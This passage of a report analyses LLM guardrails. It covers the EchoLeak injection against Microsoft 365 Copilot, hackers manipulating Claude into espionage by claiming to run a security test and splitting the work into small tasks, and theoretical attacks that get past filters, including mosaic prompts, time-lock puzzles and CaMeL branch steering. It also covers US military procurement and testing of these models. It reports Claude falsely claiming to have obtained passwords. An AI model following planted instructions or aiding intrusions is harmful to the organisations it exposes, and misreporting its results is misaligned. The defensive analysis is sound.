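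These rates are for a single attempt, but a determined user can make many. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

These comparisons also treat all successful jailbreaks as roughly equal. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a way to grade them that takes account of how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. A public jailbreak that anyone can paste in would presumably rank above one that takes an expert 30 hours and leaves the model half as good at science, though both count equally in a plain success rate.

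### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organization's email and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with instructions planted in it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak the documents' contents. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

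The attack had to get past several Microsoft guardrails: a filter for planted instructions, a measure that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which websites the answers could load images from. The email got past the filter because it read like a message to the employee and never mentioned an AI system. The link removal missed one way of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the list of permitted websites could pass the data to an outsider.

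The filter failed much as the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did. The successful attacks in those tests often looked like routine office messages. The other two failures were ordinary software faults that programmers know how to repair. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration by researchers that such a theft was possible against a live product with several layers of defense, not evidence that one occurred.

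### Claude in an espionage campaign

The other well-known case of 2025 was a real attack. In November, Anthropic revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had manipulated Claude into breaching companies and government agencies around the world, Cybersecurity Dive reports. According to Anthropic, the hackers targeted about 30 organizations, got into a small number of them, and used the model for 80% to 90% of the work.

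The hackers got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by telling the model that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and by dividing the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Real security firms send requests like these every day. Claude could not check whether the targets had agreed to a test, so a stricter guardrail would also have turned away many honest customers.

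Monitoring, another layer of defense, did eventually work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, banned accounts as it identified them and notified organizations that the hackers had attacked. Monitoring can connect small tasks that each look innocent, which a check on one request at a time can't do. But the detection came too late for the organizations that the hackers had already broken into.

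Claude's errors, which were unrelated to its guardrails, also hindered the campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a good view of how the hackers used Claude but saw much less of their other activity. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, though the disclosure also embarrassed it. Two US senators, Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst, later wrote to the national cyber director to ask how the government was tracking such attacks.

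### Cases reported in 2026

News reports from 2026 are less informative about guardrails. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. The guardrails may be why they failed, but missiles are difficult to build, and the users might have failed even with a fully cooperative model. ABC News also reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings. Someone planning a shooting can ask many questions that would be harmless from anyone else, so these cases may not have involved a jailbreak.

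Nobody can calculate a success rate from incidents like these, because companies can disclose only the misuse they notice, and they miss attackers who get past both the filters and the monitoring. The number of failed attempts is just as uncertain, because a user who gives up after a few refusals looks much like one who triggered the refusals by accident.

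## Limits proved in theory, and designs that come with guarantees

Attackers have eventually gotten past nearly every filter described so far, but that doesn't show that a better filter would also fail. Some computer scientists have tried to settle the question with proofs. Others limit what a hijacked model can do instead of relying on recognizing attacks, and a few of their designs come with guarantees.

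### Filters that have to judge meaning

Language models read and write code, so a filter may have to decide whether a program is harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that no procedure can always decide such questions correctly, because of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. For any program Q, one can write a second program that runs Q to the end and then deletes the user's files. The second program does harm only if Q finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

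The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out an overcautious filter. For example, a filter that refuses all code lets no harmful program through, but it makes the model useless for programming.

Their second argument covers texts of limited length, which makes it more relevant to real products. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that a coded answer is as forbidden as the plain one if the user can decode it. If a filter reads only the answers, and permits some texts but forbids others, a user can invent a code that pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones, so that a text about gardening stands for one about tax fraud. The filter cannot detect whether the gardening text is a disguise, so it has to forbid that text too.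 The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

In practice, an attacker doesn't have the forbidden text in advance and would have to ask the model to disguise its answer with a general code, such as encryption. Models also make mistakes when they do this, as the drop in Claude Opus 4's science scores showed. And the argument doesn't cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

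Reading both is less useful if each request is harmless on its own. A user can split a forbidden request into permitted parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and put the answers together, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, needs a function that encrypts files, but so do many legitimate programs. The hackers who used Claude for espionage divided up their work in much the same way.

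In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to work out the forbidden text, convert it to binary and report one digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 conversations, and the model has to work out exactly the same text every time. Ordinary mosaic prompts are more practical, but they help experts more than novices because the attacker has to know how the parts fit together.

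Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use its usual tools, such as access controls and user monitoring. They also describe one kind of filter that could be complete. It permits only requests and answers from a list that somebody has checked in advance, including their combinations, which turns the model into a large lookup table.

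### Filters weaker than the model

A filter normally uses much less computing power than the model it protects. If it were equally powerful, the operator could use it in place of the model, but would then need a way to keep the filter safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

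Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its author can do quickly but everyone else can do only slowly. The author multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The puzzle is to find

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and taking the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know p and q has to do all t squarings one after another. The author can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, the exponent shrinks to 16, and the author gets the answer, 31, with four squarings instead of a million. Real puzzles use enormous primes, since anyone can factor 55.

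The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and gets a string that looks random. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the attacker has an ordinary model write an innocent-looking prompt, such as a question about vacation plans, using this string in place of its random numbers. The target model recovers the string from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a genuine question about vacations.

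Ball and colleagues designed the target model in their proof to look for hidden puzzles. They admit that this behavior is contrived, and they prove only that such models can exist. But they argue that attacks in computer security have often looked artificial until someone used them. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered a theoretical edge case.

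Two other theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. An honest developer's model wouldn't do this, but one that a saboteur had tampered with might.

Ball and colleagues also construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The harm appears only when someone acts on the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

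### What follows for a real filter

These results mean that no vendor can honestly promise a filter that works with any model, lets ordinary requests through and stops every attack. They don't provide a failure rate, because the same theorems apply to a filter that an expert can break in 10 minutes and to one that takes over 7 hours. They also apply to the simple program that checked replies for a known secret and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In principle, a model could encode the secret in a way the program doesn't recognize, but no attacker in that test managed to make this happen.

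Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, since a filter may work well enough on a model that doesn't search for hidden puzzles. Neither their results nor those of Glukhov and colleagues cover filters that read the model's internal state, as the first stage of Anthropic's production filter does, though such filters may still fail.

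Proving that a guardrail works would require an exact statement of what it has to prevent. Researchers had such a statement for image classifiers, and could sometimes prove that no change to the pixels within a set limit would alter the label. Rando and colleagues see little hope of a similar proof for harmful text, because nobody has a formal definition of harm or a limit on what an attacker may type. It's also unclear what counts as a successful attack. For example, if a user types a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful output but gives the user nothing new.

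The lack of a definition also distorts measurement. If a guardrail used the same language model to block answers as the tester used to judge them, it would block everything the judge considers harmful and get a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific progress choose narrower problems that they can state exactly. One such problem is whether planted text can make an agent take an action that its user didn't ask for. Actions are easier to define than harm, because a tool call has a name and definite inputs that ordinary code can check.

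### Instructions and data in one channel

The usual fix for SQL injection is a parameterized query, a command with a blank in it. The database parses the command before filling the blank with the visitor's input, so the input can be false but can't add a command. Some ARM processors enforce a similar separation in memory by tagging each region with its purpose. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as a single run of tokens.

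David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on his behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. A designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call, and restrict those tools with ordinary code. He suggests that if an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

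### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, restores the separation outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to pair a privileged language model, which plans actions but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL combines these models with labels on data, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Their team includes researchers from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

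Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the team's messages and email him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs it.

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What planted text could change | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
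| Read the team's messages | Interpreter, using the chat tool | Nothing | Untrusted |
| Extract Bob's address from them | Quarantined model | The address it returns | Untrusted |
| Email "Meeting at 3 p.m." to that address | Interpreter, after checking the labels | Who gets the email, if the check allows it | None needed |

One of the messages might contain a planted instruction to forward the team's files to a stranger. The plan has no step that forwards files, and the instruction can't add one because the privileged model never reads the message. The instruction could still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's.

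CaMeL catches this by labeling each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. If the policy requires a recipient's address to come from the user, the interpreter refuses to send an email to an address that came from anywhere else.

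The interpreter would refuse even if nobody had planted anything, because Bob's real address also comes from the messages. The user would have to type it in. A policy based on who may read a value is sometimes more convenient, since it could let the assistant send a calendar entry to anyone already invited to the event.

### How much security, and at what cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 legitimate runs, about half as many as with the policies off. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with a different model, and it completed the same share of banking tasks, 6 of 16. Across all four of the benchmark's settings, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. The model Nikolaou and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5, is fairly small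 and often wrote plans that didn't do what the user wanted, so a stronger one should do better.

The fixed plan stopped most attacks without the labels. Garby and colleagues count 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. Even in the other 47 pairings, CaMeL with its policies off resisted 138 of 141 runs on one model. The policies therefore blocked few more attacks while halving utility. They would probably matter more in a real attack. These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, whereas an attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to change values instead of adding steps.

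A 0% success rate against CaMeL is still better evidence than a 0% rate against a filter, because rewording an attack may get it past a filter but cannot add a step to a plan that the interpreter already has.

### What CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL restricts what an agent does but does not check whether the text it reads is true. Planted text can still make the quarantined model return a false summary that the user may believe. False content can also misdirect an action. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers consider this outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of any design that tracks where data come from, because the user asked the agent to follow the file.

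A fixed plan also works badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. In another banking task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's privileged model twice wrote a plan that could call any tool the file named. These plans gave the attacker control through the file, and the attacks succeeded.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, since they normally look at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a pop-up notice about cookies. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Without this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the test's automatically scored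 tasks. With it, the system completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

The branches give attackers a new target. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent followed its branch for cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both defenses.

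They also tested FIDES, a related design from Microsoft that plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted tool results from the planner. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL.

Labels can miss some leaks as well. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues formally that planted text can't add a tool call to an agent with this two-model design. It also finds that labels aren't enough for every plan if they track data but not the plan's branches. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to cover branches, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps in its tracking.

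The first gap involves steps that the plan skips. Suppose a bank balance is secret. A plan sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so CaMeL never labels "rich" as depending on the balance. The plan can then email "rich" to an outsider, revealing that the balance is high.

The second gap comes from retries. When a policy blocks a plan, CaMeL may try again, and whether a plan was blocked can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data. Fourteen such facts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Both leaks require a plan with a particular structure, and an outsider can't write the plan, so these leaks are probably less dangerous than false content.

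### Designs that build on CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three such agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents handled an instruction planted in the database as data, so it did no harm there. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

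Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. To fix it, they have agents pass instructions and data to each other separately and keep the labels on the data.

They tested this on five models, running 949 attacked tasks on each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy. The attacks were static, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so the figures don't measure how well the system would withstand an adaptive attacker.

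On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The remedy lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point. Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

Garby and colleagues try to recover the lost utility by allowing exceptions. Their agent, Randori, can write a plan that "endorses" an untrusted value, such as the payment details in a file the user named. They have a computer-checked proof that the labels control the flow of information in any plan without endorsements, and that an endorsement affecting trust doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times by replacing the payment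 request in a file the plan had endorsed.

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to require, for example, that a person approve before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. In a made-up scenario at a security operations center, the researchers altered a safe plan in seven ways, each breaking one such rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven altered plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result is weak evidence of how often CaMeL would fail in practice.

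CaMeLoT can also stop a user from skipping a required step. In another test, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval and isolate the computer. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, but CaMeL allowed it.

### Simpler rules about privileges

An organization can get some of this protection without rebuilding its agents around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, in any one session, an agent have no more than two of these properties:

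- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The rule draws on Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta".

An email assistant that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so an instruction planted in one email could make it send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. Removing any one property prevents this. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work with an account that contains nothing private, or ask for approval before writing to an untrusted recipient.

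The rule works only as well as the restriction that enforces it. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three properties when researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and gaps in Microsoft's limits on outside communication let the data out.

David C recommends an even shorter rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

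Both rules are cruder than CaMeL. If the user types Bob's address, CaMeL can read the team's messages and email him without asking for approval. Under Meta's rule, an assistant with access to private messages would need approval or a list of trusted recipients. But the rules are much easier to check, because a buyer can apply them to an agent's list of tools and data sources without running any attacks.

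Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that approval is impractical for agents that work in the background. The rule also does not prevent false content. An agent that reads untrusted documents and only writes summaries for its user can follow the rule and still mislead the user.

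## What the US military has bought, tested and required

Much of the work the US military has bought language models to do is paperwork, including summarizing documents, where planted text can mislead the user. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarizing policy documents and reviewing contracting materials among the tasks for the military version. Outsiders write some of those materials, so a company bidding for a contract could hide an instruction in its proposal for the model to recommend the company, as the job candidate in David C's example did with his CV.

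Public documents describe in fair detail how quickly the military adopted these models and how it protects the data they handle, but contain very little information about how well the guardrails withstand attacks.

### Three chatbots and hundreds of thousands of agents

The Defense Department opened its GenAI.mil portal on December 9, 2025, to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. According to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra and was due to switch soon to GPT-5.6 Terra.

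Use grew quickly. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, Harper (2026) quotes an estimate by James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. MeriTalk gives an official count of more than 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by the end of August 2026. Mazol repeated that figure three weeks later and added that about half a million people seemed to use the tools nearly every day.

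*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number from the Pentagon's top AI official. One week's users can't outnumber the portal's total users, so either the 1.7 million total was out of date by then or one of the figures counts something other than individual people.

With this many users, even a guardrail with a low attack success rate can fail regularly. If one in 10,000 of the half million heavy users opened a document containing a planted instruction each day, there would be 50 attempts a day, and a guardrail that let through 2% of them would fail about once a day.

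Staff can also build their own agents with Agent Designer, a tool Google added in March 2026 (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). A senior official said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents (DefenseScoop 2026), and by late June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office put the number in the hundreds of thousands (CDAO 2026).

The counts probably include very different kinds of agents. Some may be little more than saved instructions for filling out a travel form, while others may be able to change files or send messages, and a successful injection would do far more harm in those. Tests of Gemini or ChatGPT before release could not have covered the agents that staff built afterwards, each with its own instructions and data. Either somebody has to review each agent, or the portal has to restrict what any of them can do.

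Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said in background talks that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. They gave disaster planning, supply and maintenance updates, and transport requests as examples of intended uses. A single failure is less dangerous in these uses than in combat, though a false supply update could still do damage in a crisis.

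Mazol said the department would also put the models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### What Impact Level 5 covers

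All three products on GenAI.mil are accredited at Impact Level 5. The levels indicate how sensitive the information handled by a cloud service may be. Level 2 is for information approved for public release, and level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is not meant for the public. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. These definitions come from the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a set of slides by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for military cloud services.

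To assess a service for level 5, the department starts with the "High" version of FedRAMP, the civilian government's program for approving cloud services, and adds its own controls, according to Microsoft's customer guidance. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the current rulebook, covers where the data may be and under whose law, how to keep different impact levels apart, and what the provider may do with the department's data. On these subjects, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT Mil keeps data within the government's environment and that the company does not use them to train its public models.

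Without these controls, a draft war plan or a sailor's medical file could end up on a server that other customers share. But they mostly concern where information goes, and an injection can succeed without sending information anywhere it shouldn't go. In the example of the dishonest bidder, the attack succeeds even though every hosting control works. The proposal arrives through the proper channel, the model reads it on an approved server, and an authorized official receives the slanted summary.

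The controls would help more against data theft. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed a way to send stolen data to an outside server, and an isolated government environment should offer fewer ways to do that.

When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, wrote in its release that the level 5 certification made the tools "secure for operational use". The certification can't support a claim that broad. The department also advertised that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search to reduce fabrication. Searching may well do that, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page some chance of getting text into the model's input.

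A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that staff can refresh. If this means the model reads stored copies of web pages, an attacker would have to wait for the next refresh to try a new version of a planted text. That would slow an attack that depends on feedback, but it wouldn't stop a text the attacker had already perfected on the commercial product.

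The accreditation is also limited because it applies to a cloud service offering, and the model inside a service can change. ChatGPT Mil's planned switch from GPT-5.4 Terra to GPT-5.6 Terra came soon after its launch, and results for the first model don't carry over to the second. Yin and colleagues' attacker beat GPT-5.6 Terra in nearly half of test cases, but those tests didn't include any filters the military version adds.

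The Pentagon may make further changes to reduce costs. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that he was worried about a shortage of computing capacity and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job. That is sensible, but a cheaper model may be easier to attack. Yin and colleagues' method succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against the more expensive Terra.

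### The months of testing before ChatGPT Mil

Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it came out at the end of August. Nextgov describes the delay as "months of security testing".

The most detailed public description of such testing comes from a former defense official who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Nextgov. The official called the process "arduous". It requires finding computing resources, keeping track of users and their security conditions, assembling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask it. DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

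NSA's part sounds like red-teaming, and its staff are probably as good at it as anyone. But breaking into the environment is a different task from getting the model to follow a planted instruction. An attacker who plants an instruction doesn't need to break in, because the user brings in the text that contains it. NSA may have tested that too, but the former official was describing how the department prepares models in general, and the description is too short to show whether it did.

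The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil gives the accreditation and a list of features but doesn't mention attack tests. OpenAI refers to safeguards "at the model and platform level" but gives no results. Neither announcement includes an attack success rate for the military version, a query budget, or the attackers' goal.

Adaptive tests may have taken place even though no results are public. The results could be classified, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help an adversary. But a success rate and a query budget would reveal much less, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published such figures for their commercial products. Without them, an outsider can't distinguish a system that withstood months of determined attack from one whose guardrails nobody attacked. In GAO's covert tests, the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all produced usable attack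 plans, which is a reason not to assume that the military's versions have withstood such attacks.

### Clinicians as red-teamers

The department has published more about an earlier exercise with a different aim, a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot that CDAO ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. CDAO announced the results in January 2025, and DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* describes how the pilot worked.

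More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system volunteered to test three well-known language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias and told participants to make up realistic cases instead of using real patients' records. The participants reported over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

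Medical staff are well suited to finding medical mistakes that a security specialist would probably miss, such as a drug allergy left out of a summary. A department spokesperson said the findings included demographic biases that could affect military healthcare, but gave few other details.

The pilot is weak evidence about guardrails. Its 200 participants produced 800 findings, but without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The total also combines biases with vulnerabilities, and potential problems with any that the organizers confirmed. Most importantly, the participants were told to simulate real work, such as asking for clinical advice, whereas an attacker would write whatever unusual input served his purpose.

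CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The playbook could be more useful for security than the datasets, because participants in each new exercise could adapt their attacks to the product being tested. The datasets would be static, so they would mainly show whether a new product repeats the mistakes of three older models.

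OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reprints the official announcement, mentions another department exercise, in spring 2024, that offered a financial bounty for finding faults. This is closer to the prize competitions that produced many successful attacks on commercial models. Both exercises took place well before GenAI.mil opened, so neither tested the products that staff use now.

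Operational testing also has a gap, because DoD's manual on testing AI-enabled systems leaves out generative AI for now. Section 1507 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the secretary of defense from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Those teams could test language models, but the section doesn't require them to.

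### What Congress has required

Section 1512 of the same act contains the clearest legal requirement on the subject. It gave the secretary of defense 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for all the department's AI systems. The president signed the act on December 18, 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil opened, so the policy was due by June 16, 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025) names both "adversarial prompt injection" and "model jailbreaks" among the threats that the policy must address. It also calls for standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, so that AI systems resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Naming the two attacks separately is an advance, because people often confuse them. But Congress let the department decide what counts as a test. A policy that had vendors replay a fixed list of known injections would arguably comply, and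 GPT-5 Mini with no guardrail would have had a perfect score on such a test.

Section 1512 also required a review of how well the department's existing practices work, with a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in the department's defenses against AI-specific threats and assess the risks from authorized and unauthorized AI software. A thorough report could answer many of the questions that the public announcements leave open.

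It also has to analyze whether commercial "runtime capabilities" could help defend the department's AI systems. These presumably include filters that check a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. Nasr and colleagues got past four such filters in most scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a favorable assessment based on vendors' own figures would be a poor reason to buy one.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the department met either deadline, because the act doesn't require it to publish the policy or the report. The release on ChatGPT Mil came out on the day the report was due and mentions neither. That is slight evidence at best of a missed deadline, since a product announcement would be unlikely to discuss a report to Congress.

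Section 1513 directs the secretary to write a security framework for AI and then to change the defense purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The framework covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department. The secretary had to give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026.

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework to cover insider threats, poisoned training data, model theft, adversarial tampering, monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want to steal. The list does not include prompt injection or jailbreaks. The department could cover them under "adversarial tampering" or under the general instruction to address every relevant aspect of security, but it could also read tampering more narrowly,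 as altering the model itself.

Section 1513 leads to binding rules for vendors, but it doesn't mention the attacks named in Section 1512, which gives orders only to the department. Unless the department connects the two sections, a vendor could meet its contractual duties by guarding its model's parameters well, even if the model obeys instructions hidden in a document.

Section 1533 could close the gap. It creates a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models in development and purchasing. The framework is to include performance standards, security requirements and testing procedures, and an adaptive test would fit under the last of these. Section 1534 sets up a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments and training, where testers could attack an agent without endangering real files.

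Section 1521, however, may discourage adaptive testing, because it adds mandatory deadlines for officials who decide whether cloud-hosted services may run on the department's networks. Deadlines can prevent pointless delay, but an adaptive test has no natural end, and an official short of time may well settle for the report the vendor has already supplied.

### A purchasing memo and a Senate bill

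In October 2026 the Pentagon showed that it can write requirements about a model's behavior into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees contracting policy. The memo carries out a presidential order that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. Tenaglia gave buyers three templates. The first helps them choose what information to demand from vendors, the second tells vendors which documents to submit with a bid, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

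As Harper describes them, the templates cover truthfulness and neutrality, not resistance to attack. The two overlap, because a model that answers honestly on its own can still give a false summary when a document contains instructions to do so. A vendor could therefore document that its model is truthful even though any outsider can make it untruthful. The same three-part format would work just as well for attack tests.

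According to one of the attachments, companies closer to the original developer can usually provide more information about a model. This matters for guardrails too, because a reseller may be unable to explain how the developer tested the model or which version a test covered.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the department more information after a purchase. The bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. It would probably cover the main suppliers, because the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in 2025.

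Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the department who has access to their models' parameters, what security incidents they suspect, and when users have evaded a model's safeguards in the past. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

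The list of past evasions could be very useful, because a vendor sees attacks on all its customers, and an attack that works on the commercial ChatGPT may also work on ChatGPT Mil. But the department would learn only what vendors had noticed, and a vendor that looked less carefully would have less to report. The seven days would start only when the vendor discovers that a problem is "material", which could be disputed. As Vincent describes the bill, it would require disclosure but wouldn't require the vendor or the department to attack the product. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

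### The dispute with Anthropic

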